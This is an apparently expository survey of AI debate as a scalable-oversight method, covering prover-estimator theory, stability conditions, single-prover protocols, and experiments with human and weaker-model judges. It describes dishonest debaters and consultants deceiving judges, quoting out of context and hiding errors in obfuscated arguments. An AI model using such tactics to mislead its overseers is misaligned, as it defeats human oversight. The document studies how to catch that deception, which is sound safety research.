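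In the simplest protocol, Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step. Bob either accepts her record or names one step he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step, and consults a person if the step needs human judgement. If Alice has made a mistake, Bob can find it by repeating her work, because each step either follows from earlier ones or rests on a human answer that he can predict. Her record therefore contains none of the claims that obfuscated arguments depend on, which neither debater can settle.

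The table shows how the work grows with the task. *T* is the number of steps, *S* is the memory the task needs, *l* is the length of a question put to a person, and *K* measures how sensitive the result is to small changes in people's answers. Each entry leaves out a constant factor.

| Version | Honest debater's work | Judge's work | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| People always give the same answer | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | Constant |
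| The same, with cross-examination | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | Constant |
| People's answers vary, with cross-examination | *K*² *T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² |

The first version repeatedly halves the part in dispute, like the debate about a sum. Cross-examining separate copies of the debaters allows the simpler protocol with a full record. In the first two versions, the honest debater always wins. Similar results hold when Alice must first come up with the plan or solution and then justify it.

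A real person is needed only to answer the questions put to the judge, because the debaters rely on what they have learned about human judgement. A person still decides the disputed step, which is an advantage over having a model that imitates the judge check the whole argument. But the person does this only during training. When the finished model answers a user, Bob still looks for mistakes, but nobody checks whether he is right to object or stay silent.

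### When people disagree about a step

People may disagree on a question such as whether a study is flawed, so in the third version Alice states the probability that a person would say yes, and a random draw decides which answer the computation uses. To make the draw, Alice and Bob each supply a number between 0 and 1, add the two, and drop any whole part. The result is random as long as one of them chose at random, so neither can rig the draw alone.

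Bob can stop the debate at any step and challenge Alice's probability. If she said that 75% of people would call a study flawed, the judge asks many people whether the study is flawed. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

Small errors can add up over a long task, so the guarantee depends on *K*. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most some amount, the probability of the final result must change by less than *K* times that amount. For example, some instructions might give a positive result only if 100 separate judgements are all "yes". If the chance of each yes falls from 100% to 99%, the chance of a positive result falls from 100% to about 37%. The result changes by 63 percentage points when each answer changes by one, so *K* must be more than 63. The protocol saves human effort only if *K* grows more slowly than the square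 root of the number of steps.

The honest debater is guaranteed to win only 60% of these debates, though a majority vote over 101 independent debates would raise this to about 98%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also had a computer verify a version of the proof that uses different constants. The number of human judgements is constant but can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol and *K* = 1, the judge has to tell whether Alice's probability is within about 0.17 percentage points of the truth, which takes about 20 million human answers. The researchers did not try to make the protocol practical.

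The proofs also treat human judgement as correct by definition. They allow random disagreement, but the researchers leave open what happens when people are wrong about some kinds of question. Irving notes in a forum discussion that if people are systematically biased, the full procedure may be unsafe even before debate is used to shorten it.

### Prover-estimator debate, move by move

Writing out every step can be too much work. To defend a large program, for example, a model would have to document every part in enough detail to answer any plausible objection. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 paper by the same three researchers, proposes a protocol that goes back to following one branch of an argument at a time. One debater, the prover, defends an answer, and the other, the estimator, assigns probabilities.

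1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
4. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
5. A random draw from these probabilities marks each subclaim true or false, which makes the original claim true or false. The prover is rewarded or penalised according to how this result compares with the probability in step 2.
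6. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate continues from step 2.
7. At the last level, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

In steps 5 and 7, a true result counts as 1 and a false one as 0. If the prover said "too low", its reward is the result minus the estimator's probability. If it said "too high", its reward is the probability minus the result. If it said "about right", its reward is 0. The estimator always receives the negative of the prover's reward, which discourages it from contradicting its earlier estimates or disagreeing with the human judgement.

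The prover also receives a small starting reward, which is larger on average when the estimator agrees with its answer. If the estimator is well informed, this gives the prover a reason to answer correctly.

### Why the estimator need not find the error

Suppose a prover claims that a ten-part argument is sound, which requires all ten parts to be true. One part is false, and neither debater knows which, but the estimator knows there is an error somewhere. It gives the whole argument a 0% probability of being sound and each part a 90% probability of being true, and it states that exactly one part is false. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing in step 5 and then has to contest one of the parts.

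| What the prover says | Reward if the part is true (9 in 10) | Reward if the part is false (1 in 10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "90% is too low" | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| "90% is too high" | −0.1 | +0.9 | 0 |
| "99% is too high", if the estimator had said 99% | −0.01 | +0.99 | +0.09 |

The prover cannot gain on average from an error it cannot locate, as long as the estimator reports its uncertainty accurately. If the estimator is overconfident, as in the last row, the prover can gain. Under the rules of the physics debates, the honest debater would have had to pick the false part, with a 1 in 10 chance of being right.

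If all ten parts are true and the prover knows it, the estimator loses 0.1 every time with the same estimates, because the prover can correctly say "too low" about any part.

The general proof shows that for any prover there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover cannot, on average over many questions, distinguish from the truth. The estimator needs only limited computation beyond the prover's. The researchers construct it by starting with equal probabilities and correcting them whenever the prover could detect a difference. Each correction requires the true answers, so this procedure cannot be run, and the proof does not show that training will find such an estimator.

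The estimator's work also grows quickly with the number of subclaims, because it must consider every combination of true and false. The bound contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per split. This factor is 64 for two subclaims, 4,096 for four and about a billion for ten. The proof is therefore useful only if the prover splits each claim into a few subclaims.

### The stability condition

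An honest prover has a different problem, because a dishonest estimator can reject a sound argument by casting a little doubt on every part. In the ten-part example, giving each part a 10% chance of being false is enough to reject the whole argument. When a person confirms the part that the prover contests, the estimator loses only 0.1. With 1,000 parts, the estimator would need to give each part only a 0.1% chance of being false, and would lose 0.001.

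The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires arguments to be stable. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*. A smaller *ρ* means the conclusion depends less on any small change in the evidence.

The paper's example of a stable argument is about whether most studies of a drug show it works. If two thirds of them do, a critic has to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to eliminate the majority.

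| Argument | Chance of error per subclaim that could overturn it | *ρ* |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 parts must be true | 10% | 10 |
| All 1,000 parts must be true | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Most studies must be favourable, and two thirds are | 25% for each favourable study | 4 |

For the drug, *ρ* is 4 whether there are 12 studies or 1,200. Long mathematical proofs are the clearest example of arguments that fail the condition, because one false step can invalidate everything after it. The researchers suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and debate only the less exact parts.

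The protocol multiplies the reward by *ρ* at each new level to stop the estimator from gaining by raising many small doubts. When the estimator is eventually caught lying, it loses more than it gained from its earlier lies.

Stability makes the protocol useful, but the protocol protects against false arguments even without it. A dishonest prover cannot expect to profit from an unstable argument. However, a prover with a correct but unstable argument may also fail, because the protocol cannot distinguish that argument from a false one. The prover needs only one stable way to defend its answer, even if there are many unstable ones.

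### What the theorem guarantees

In a debate with *d* levels of splitting, an honest prover that can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument earns at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average. A prover that answers only a share *a* of questions correctly earns at most about *a*/*ρ*^(*d*+1) against a suitable estimator. With *ρ* = 4 and three levels, these bounds are 0.0039 for the honest prover and about 0.0031 for one that is right 80% of the time. The honest prover earns more, but the gap between the bounds is less than a thousandth of the reward for settling the last claim.

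Small differences make training slow. The number of debates needed to get a useful signal grows like *ρ* to the power of *d*, which for *ρ* = 4 is 64 at three levels and about a million at ten. With an opponent that chose subclaims at random, it would grow like *q* to the power of *d*. The protocol therefore needs far fewer debates only when *ρ* is much smaller than *q*. But a large *q* makes the estimator's work grow very fast, so this reduction is hard to achieve in practice.

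The researchers also prove that the prover will answer almost all questions correctly at equilibrium if it can nearly always find a stable argument whose subclaims it can answer. They use a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then finds the best response. For training, they recommend updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover. Developers could tell whether training had worked from the prover's average reward, which would be too low if the prover often answered wrongly.

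The guarantee holds only on average, so the judge may still reward the wrong side in a particular debate. The original proof contained an error. A July 2026 revision corrects the definition of stability and credits three new co-authors with finding and fixing the mistake.

### How little of a debate the judge has to read

The effort a protocol requires also depends on how much the judge has to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) a judge must read, from the question and the debate combined, to be certain of the right answer. They assume the honest debater plays perfectly.

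| Type of question | Bits the judge must read |
|---|---|
| The answer depends on all *n* bits of the question | At least log₂ *n* |
| A circuit of *s* logic gates can work out the answer | At most log₂ *s* + 3 |
| A circuit at most *D* gates deep can work out the answer | At most *D* + 1 |
| An efficient debate can decide the answer | At most a constant times log *n* |

A logic gate combines one or two bits by a fixed rule, such as giving 1 only if both inputs are 1. For the second row, Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of a gate whose output he says is wrong. With a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits, made up of the gate's 20-bit number, its output and its two inputs. A judge who reads random positions and accepts an error rate of up to one third could read at most three bits fewer than the minimum in the first row.

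The paper's conclusion cites about 20 queries for a million-bit question, regardless of the problem's complexity. That figure is close to the minimum, and the general upper bound can be higher. For a circuit with 10¹⁸ gates, for example, the bound in the second row is 63 bits, which is still small.

Twenty-three bits are about as much data as three letters of ordinary text, but the number of bits is a poor guide to how long a person would need. Deciding whether a medical study is flawed produces only one bit and might take an afternoon. A person would also need to understand the question and the disputed step. The bit count excludes the length of the debate and the debaters' work, and the results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. The researchers list human judgements and debaters with limited computing power as open problems. To estimate the hours required, developers would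 need to know how long people take to settle a disputed step and how often they get it wrong.

### One AI system instead of two

Debate needs two models of similar ability, and one of them has to argue for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether developers can rely on these conditions. They study interactive proofs, in which a single powerful but untrusted model, the prover, tries to convince a weaker verifier.

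For purely mathematical tasks, one prover can convince a verifier of anything in PSPACE, just as two debaters can. The usual methods fail when some steps depend on human judgement, because they require an exact mathematical description of every step. No single-prover protocol can handle all such tasks efficiently, because some results depend on every human answer being right, and the verifier then has to check every answer.

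Chen and colleagues look at tasks whose result would stay the same if a small share of the human answers changed. For example, if a result can withstand errors in 5% of the answers, a lying model has to falsify more than 5% of them to change it. Checking 60 answers at random would catch at least one false answer more than 95% of the time. The verifier also has to confirm that the model asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly, which the protocols do with techniques from interactive proofs and cryptography.

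If a task's result can withstand errors in a share *ε* of the answers, the number of human judgements needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/*ε*. Some versions of the protocol are secure against provers with unlimited computing power. The most efficient version for such tasks needs only a fixed number of exchanges, but it is secure only against provers with limited computing power.

The researchers argue that important results should be robust in this way because people make mistakes, and that developers could make a task more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people. But an argument with one hidden error among 1,000 necessary steps is not robust, so this approach does not solve the hardest cases of obfuscation.

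Another of their protocols needs only one outside answer, but the answers must follow a low-degree polynomial, a formula simple enough that a false value is hard to fit in with the rest. A database can be converted into this form. It is less clear how to convert human judgement.

### A person who may get the check wrong

In the protocols above, human answers define what is right, and an algorithm acts as the verifier. Zhang and colleagues make a person the verifier and allow for mistakes. The user asks one language model to support a claim, then runs a series of checks. The user rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it after enough passes.

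The strength of each pass depends on two probabilities. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes with a probability of at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The user starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by this number after each pass. The user accepts the claim only when the score reaches 20, which keeps the chance of accepting a false claim to at most 5%. This limit holds even if the model adapts its answers to earlier checks.

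One of the paper's examples checks the product of two large matrices (tables of numbers). A person can multiply both the matrices and the claimed product by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results, without multiplying the two matrices together. If the product is wrong, this exposes the error at least half the time, so *q* is 0.5. The table applies the paper's formulas to this check, assuming a 5% limit on false acceptance and a model that always gives adequate answers.

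| Chance that the person does each check correctly | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a correct product |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 53% |
| 95% | 5 | 77% |
| 99% | 5 | 95% |

The last column shows the worst case, in which any mistake leads the person to reject the product. Even so, a fairly careful person may reject many correct claims. Smaller checks help only if people do them much more reliably than one large check. Zhang and colleagues model how effort, expertise and tiredness affect reliability, but they have not measured these effects.

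Random checks are much less useful when each one has little chance of finding an error. In the conference schedule with 20 requirements, even a perfect organiser would need to pass 59 random checks to reach the 5% limit, because the same requirement can be checked more than once. Checking each requirement once would take only 20 checks.

In simulations on difficult science and general knowledge questions, a second language model acted as the verifier. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others. In two further tests, the verifier rejected most of the wrong answers that the prover had been told to defend. No people took part, so the simulations do not show how reliably a human would do the checks.

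### A first attempt to train the debaters

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested whether ordinary training could produce the behaviour that prover-estimator theory predicts. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer to a reading question from QuALITY was correct, and the prover split that claim into subclaims. The prover and estimator both started from the same small language model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. In place of a human judge, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 judged the final subclaims by majority vote over several checks.

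Training ran for up to 100 rounds. The estimator learned after every round, directly from the difference between its probabilities and the judge's labels, which is simpler than using the reward in the original protocol. The prover learned through reinforcement learning after every fifth round, so it received at most 20 updates. This schedule roughly follows the recommendation to update the estimator more often than the prover.

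Neither model learned much:

- **The estimator's probabilities did not steadily improve.** Its accuracy stayed at around 60%, and its error varied widely from round to round.
- **The prover barely changed.** Its average reward was mostly negative, and its outputs stayed very close to those of the original model.
- **The subclaims drifted.** In a published debate from a model with three billion parameters, the first subclaim did not represent the original claim, and the next had little to do with the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, although it could read the passage.

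Runs with three and eight billion parameters also failed to show clear learning. The larger model needed four days for 120 rounds.

Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory are fundamentally mismatched with what this kind of training can learn, and that the failure is structural and not just a result of small models. Their experiments do not establish this. The prover changed so little that the experiments could not test whether the protocol's incentives lead a capable prover towards honesty or towards better lies. Poor subclaims also made the judge's labels less reliable, which gave both models less to learn from. Larger models might write better subclaims, and the eight-billion-parameter run is too small and too short to rule this out.

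The researchers acknowledge that their debates had few levels, that they did not directly train the prover to write good subclaims, and that they included no arguments with deliberately hidden errors. The results therefore don't show whether prover-estimator debate prevents obfuscation, but they do show that a straightforward implementation can fail before obfuscation becomes an issue, because the theory assumes that the prover can split a claim sensibly and the estimator can learn accurate probabilities.

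Guan and Hou recommend solving these problems separately before training the two models together. Developers would first make sure the judge's labels are consistent, then collect subclaims that follow from the original claim and train the estimator on them. They would test joint training on long arguments with hidden errors only after it worked on ordinary questions.

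## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Simpler debates, without mathematical guarantees, have produced clearer results. In most of the early experiments, the debaters had read a short story and the judge had not, so the judge depended on what the debaters quoted and said. In two experiments in 2022, the debaters' arguments did not help. In experiments in 2023 and 2024, people judged about ten percentage points more accurately after a debate than after hearing a single consultant. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared debate with different things.

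### Missing information in place of missing ability

The stories come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 6,737 four-option questions about 381 texts, most of them science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s. The question writers read each text in full. Three or five other people then read it and answered without a time limit, while another five had 45 seconds per question, enough only to skim or search for a phrase. Half of the questions form a "hard" subset, which most of the hurried readers got wrong. When three new people read the stories properly and voted, they got 89% of the hard questions right.

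Researchers usually keep two of the four options for a debate, the right answer and a tempting wrong one, and each debater defends one of them. General knowledge gives the judge almost no help in choosing between them. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge started with between 45% and 55% confidence in each answer.

Hiding the story from the judge creates a gap in knowledge, which researchers use as a substitute for the gap in ability between a person and a more capable model. They can then study debate using debaters who are no cleverer than the judge and questions with reliable answers. But the two gaps differ, because a judge who lacks only the story can understand almost any sentence quoted from it.

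A debater could win by inventing a plot, so software checks quotations against the story. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) describe a program that looks for a quotation's exact words in the story, ignoring capitals and punctuation. If it finds them, it labels the quotation as verified, and the judge is told to trust only verified quotations. The program does not check whether the words support the debater's claim, so a debater can still quote out of context. The judge then needs the opponent to supply the context.

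### Two null results in 2022

In the first of the 2022 experiments, judges had access to the story, but it was too long for them to read. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories and argue for right and wrong answers (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, 2022). Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations. Writers earned a bonus for each judge they persuaded, and a larger one if the answer they argued for was wrong. They did not respond to each other's arguments.

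The 194 judges, recruited through Mechanical Turk, had 90 seconds per question and could search the story during that time. The table shows their accuracy, grouped by who had found the wrong option tempting when Pang and colleagues tested the questions.

| What the judges saw | Tempted hurried readers | Tempted careful readers | Tempted both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story only | 70.2% | 62.5% | 68.0% |
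| Story and quotations | 74.0% | 72.3% | 73.3% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 71.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% |

The quotations helped, but adding the arguments did not. In a survey of 91 judges, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them misleading.

The researchers suspected that debate needed rebuttals, so they added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). They also used better judges, the best 16 of 32 from a pilot, and gave them five minutes per judgment with the story and quotations. Judges who saw no arguments answered 74.8% of questions correctly. Those who saw arguments answered 72.8% correctly after the first round and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. The difference was not significant. Judges could also abstain, and the arguments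 still had no significant effect when the researchers encouraged abstaining by raising the penalty for wrong answers.

The researchers judged the arguments reasonably good, rating them above 7 out of 10 on average. One question was what mattered most to an alien ship carrying off a group of people. The right answer was delivering them unharmed to its masters. The wrong answer was almost the same but called the masters bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer accurately quoted the ship's warning that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The opponent replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove that something is absent from a story, though a judge can ask the other side to quote a mention of it.

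### Competitive debaters against a lone consultant

Michael and colleagues hid the story completely from the judges and recruited stronger debaters. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates on New York University's debate team and six members of the research team.

The debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time. After that, the judge and the two debaters took turns. Each debater's statement could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, so each round revealed at most about 2% of the story. In each round, the judge could ask questions, and then gave a new probability for each answer and decided whether to continue.

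The judge's score was

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

where *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge extended the debate. A judge who extends the debate twice and ends up 90% confident scores about −0.25 if right and −3.4 if wrong. Stopping immediately with 50% on each answer scores −1. Judges therefore did best by reporting their real confidence and stopping when another round was unlikely to tell them much.

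For comparison, judges questioned a single consultant, who defended the wrong answer half the time and could write twice as much per round as a debater. The researchers then repeated both protocols with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants. The calibration error is in percentage points.

| Protocol | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | Average rounds | Calibration error | Average score |
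|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 11 | −0.89 |
| Human consultant | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 17 | −1.24 |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 16 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 as consultant | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 17 | −1.16 |

Judges were more accurate in debates between people than in human consultancies, and needed fewer rounds. These debates were also the only sessions in which judges scored better on average than they would have by stopping immediately at 50%. But the ten-point difference in accuracy was only just significant (*p* = 0.04). The researchers also started the consultancies about four months after the debates, with a somewhat different group of people, so this was not a clean randomised trial. They report further checks with partial controls.

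Human consultants who defended the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the mistaken verdicts on human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence. The most common problem in debates was that the honest debater had overlooked something useful in the story, which contributed to 46% of mistaken debate verdicts. In a quarter of mistaken debate verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

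Judges were better calibrated in debates between people, but when they were at least 95% confident, they were still right only 88% of the time.

GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted less than half as much per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. It was also bad at defending wrong answers as a consultant. Judges were right 87% of the time when it did so, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right answer. This made it harder for debate to outperform consultancy with GPT-4.

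### Debates between language models

Khan and colleagues got better debates from newer models. In their main tests, two copies of GPT-4 Turbo debated for three rounds, with the whole transcript limited to 900 words. The judges were language models and 21 people. The researchers chose the people from a group of 30 for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. In the main human test, they gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

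| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% (estimate) |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

People's unaided accuracy was measured on a separate set of 24 questions, so debate's 28-point gain over it is approximate. The comparison with consultancy is fairer, and debate's ten-point gain there was significant whether judges could comment between rounds or only read the finished transcript.

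Much of the model's 22-point gain over consultancy may come from the AI judge being too ready to believe a lone consultant. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that the judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge who did this regardless of the truth would be right only half the time.

Neither kind of judge did better than GPT-4 Turbo did when given the story. Someone who accepted the model's own answer would probably have been right slightly more often than people judging debates. The results are therefore evidence that debate helps against a model that may be defending a falsehood, but not that it improves on a model trying to answer correctly.

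People's confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy. They tended to be underconfident in debates. Verdicts given with at least 75% confidence after reading a finished transcript were 94% accurate and covered 65% of the questions. Combining the verdicts of six judges on the same question raised accuracy to as much as 98%, but there were only 47 questions, so each one changes accuracy by about two percentage points.

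### More persuasive debaters

Persuasiveness is a risky goal for a model working alone. Khan and colleagues also wanted to know whether it would be a safer goal in a debate, where both sides become more persuasive.

They measured it by how often a debater won, averaged over debates in which it defended each answer. They then converted the win rates into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win with probability

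1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

In the human tests, the strongest debater was rated 62 points above one weaker debater and 201 points above another. Those gaps give it a 59% chance of beating the first and a 76% chance of beating the second. Calculating the ratings requires only the judge's verdicts, not an answer key.

To make a debater more persuasive without retraining it, the researchers mainly used best-of-N sampling:

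1. The debater writes several arguments, usually up to 16.
2. A second model, which has not read the story, sees each argument next to a placeholder reply from the opponent.
3. The second model estimates how likely it would be to choose the debater's answer.
4. The argument with the highest estimate goes into the debate.

They also tried having a model criticise the argument so that the debater could revise it, but this helped less.

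The researchers gave each debater one rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. The rating for right answers was higher, and the gap was larger for more persuasive debaters. When a model debates a copy of itself, this gap determines the judge's accuracy. By the rating formula, the judge would be right 57% of the time with a gap of 50 points and 76% of the time with a gap of 200. On a separate set of 400 questions, judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. With consultants, judges were less accurate when the consultants were more persuasive, because selecting for persuasiveness helped consultants more when they were defending the wrong answer.

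This is encouraging for training by debate, but best-of-16 sampling puts much less pressure on a model than training does. The choice of language model also affected persuasiveness more than the sampling did, so some of the trend may show that better models are better at reading stories. When the researchers used a model other than the judge to select arguments, accuracy was lower and the trend was weaker. People also judged less accurately when the debaters were weaker, but the two weaker debaters produced similar results despite a 139-point gap in their ratings. The ratings came from AI judges, so they may be a poor measure of what persuades people.

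Khan and colleagues also warn that models trained with RLHF sometimes concede when they have to defend a falsehood. This makes the judge look more accurate without having to detect a lie. Khan and colleagues chose QuALITY partly because its tempting wrong answers make concessions less common.

### Why the results turned positive

Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons why their debates worked and those of Parrish and colleagues did not. In the debates that worked, the debaters always had to expect another reply, the judges could ask questions, and the judges could not look for the answer in the story themselves.

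| Experiment | Debaters | Rounds | Judge's access to the story | Debate compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Freelance writers | 1 | All of it, for 90 seconds | The story and quotations |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Freelance writers | 2 | All of it, for five minutes | The story and quotations |
| Michael and colleagues | Mostly competitive debaters | 2.7 on average | Quotations only | A consultant |
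| Khan and colleagues | Language models | 3 | Quotations only | A consultant |

The number of rounds is probably not the main reason. Khan and colleagues tried up to six, and AI judges were most accurate after one or two. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which trained debaters on this task, also found that judges were as accurate after one turn as after two. In the one-turn debates, neither side could directly rebut the other, so the judge may benefit mainly from hearing both cases. But people might need more rounds than AI judges, since some of the human judges in Michael and colleagues' study made mistakes by stopping too soon.

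Questions from the judge don't seem to explain the change either. In Khan and colleagues' debates, human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could comment between rounds.

The debaters' skill mattered. The human debaters in Michael and colleagues' study helped judges more than GPT-4 did, and Khan and colleagues' stronger models helped more than their weaker ones. But the writers in 2022 also wrote good arguments.

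The results most likely differ because the experiments compared debate with different things. In 2022, judges who saw no arguments still had the story and the quotations that both sides had chosen, so the experiments tested whether arguments added anything to that evidence. In the later experiments, judges who saw no debate had either nothing or a consultant who presented only one side. Debate could therefore beat consultancy in these later experiments even if only the quotations helped the judge.

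### Finding evidence or judging arguments

The main objection to the positive results is that some of debate's benefit seems to come from finding evidence rather than from better checking of arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage.

Khan and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for the objection. They had GPT-4 Turbo judge debates that contained only quotations, only arguments, or both. It was most accurate with quotations alone, much less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments alone. The arguments gave the dishonest side more opportunity to mislead. The researchers kept them in their main tests because they are more natural for people to read. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations.

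Debate also did badly when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Khan and colleagues tested GPT-4 in all three roles on ten other sets of questions, and debate was less accurate on nine of them than the best way of asking GPT-4 directly. Arguments from GPT-4 did not help Claude 2, a weaker judge, either. Because the questions were different, these results do not show how accurate a judge would be after reading both the story and the debate. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a later study also found that debate gave no significant gain over asking a weaker model directly when nothing was hidden from that model.

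In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancy, even though debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average and human consultants revealed 5.8%. This is probably because an opponent has a reason to reveal the passages that a dishonest consultant would leave out.

That helps when the evidence is long and easy to quote, as in a contract or a set of medical records, but it helps less when the answer depends on an inference. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in about a quarter of the debates that people misjudged. Michael and colleagues also point out that some expert knowledge, such as intuition built up over many cases, may have no short passage to support it.

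The design also makes debate easier than the theory assumes, because a verified quotation can settle a dispute, as a revealed pixel can. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2024 criticism that verified quotations and the debaters' privileged access to the text limit how far such experiments can test debate's theoretical advantages.

### Newer experiments with the same stories

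Two papers from 2025 used QuALITY with AI judges, so they do not update the 2024 results for people. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* varied the abilities of the debaters and the judge across several sets of questions. Its results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, suggested that a model specialised in oversight could remain effective against very persuasive debaters, and the pattern on QuALITY was similar. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* used debates about hidden stories to develop debating strategies by a process modelled on evolution.

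Repeating the experiments with current AI judges may be harder. The stories are in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues warned that GPT-4 had probably seen them during training. Khan and colleagues' judges scored only 48% without help, so they do not seem to have remembered the answers. A newer model might remember them, and researchers would then need unpublished stories to be sure it was relying on the debate.

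## Debates with no hidden evidence, judged by weaker models

Scalable oversight also has to work when the judge can see all the evidence but still cannot tell who is right. Since 2024, researchers have tested debate in this setting on questions in science, mathematics, logic and programming, usually with a weaker language model as the judge. Debate has helped less consistently on these questions than on questions about a story the judge cannot read, and in the most detailed experiments a single critique accounted for nearly all of the benefit.

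### Why the judge is a model

Weaker models can stand in for human judges, who are slow and expensive. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared several protocols using about five million model calls, a scale no study could reach with people. Researchers can also set the gap in ability between judge and debaters by swapping one model for another.

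Like a person overseeing a very capable AI system, a weaker model judging a debate lacks ability rather than information, but it may make different mistakes. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers train and select models mainly for answering questions directly, which would make judging a debate unfamiliar to the models. A judge and debaters from the same model family may also share blind spots. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which also uses a weaker model as judge, warns that this setup differs in important ways from people overseeing superhuman AI.

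An experiment with a weaker model as the judge can show that a protocol helps that kind of judge, but not whether it would help people. A protocol could help the model and not people, or the reverse. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people benefited from debate and a weaker model did not.

### Nine sets of questions in 2024

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, took 128 questions from each of nine existing collections and cut each to two answer options, usually the right answer and a random wrong one. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones, Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, all now long out of date. The consultant argued for each answer in a separate session, so it defended the wrong one half the time.

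Three of the collections, including QuALITY, came with an article that only the debaters could read. The other six had no hidden evidence and covered exam questions, graduate-level science, common misconceptions, grade-school mathematics, formal logic and college questions with images.

Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on all nine. The comparison with a judge who answered alone was less favourable:

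- **With a hidden article:** debate beat the unaided judge, but did not beat a judge who had read the article.
- **With nothing hidden:** the results were mixed. Judges that were weaker than the debaters, but not too weak, gained a little from debate or nothing at all.

Stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts, though the effect was smaller than in Khan and colleagues' experiments. Extra rounds, best-of-N sampling and step-by-step reasoning by the judge made little difference.

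Kenton and colleagues say that there would be strong evidence for debate if judges did much better with it than unaided, or did as well after a debate as after reading the article. They found neither, but they remained optimistic, partly because they had not trained any models to debate or to judge debates.

### Consultants that choose their own answer

Beating consultancy is weak evidence for debate if consultancy is a poor way to use a model. In a 2024 forum post, *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger proposed letting the consultant choose which answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues accept that assigning the consultant the wrong answer half the time probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. They assigned answers this way to imitate the worst case for RLHF, in which human ratings do not distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all.

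They therefore also tested open consultancy and a matching form of debate, open debate, in which one debater defends the answer the model would have given by itself and the other defends the alternative.

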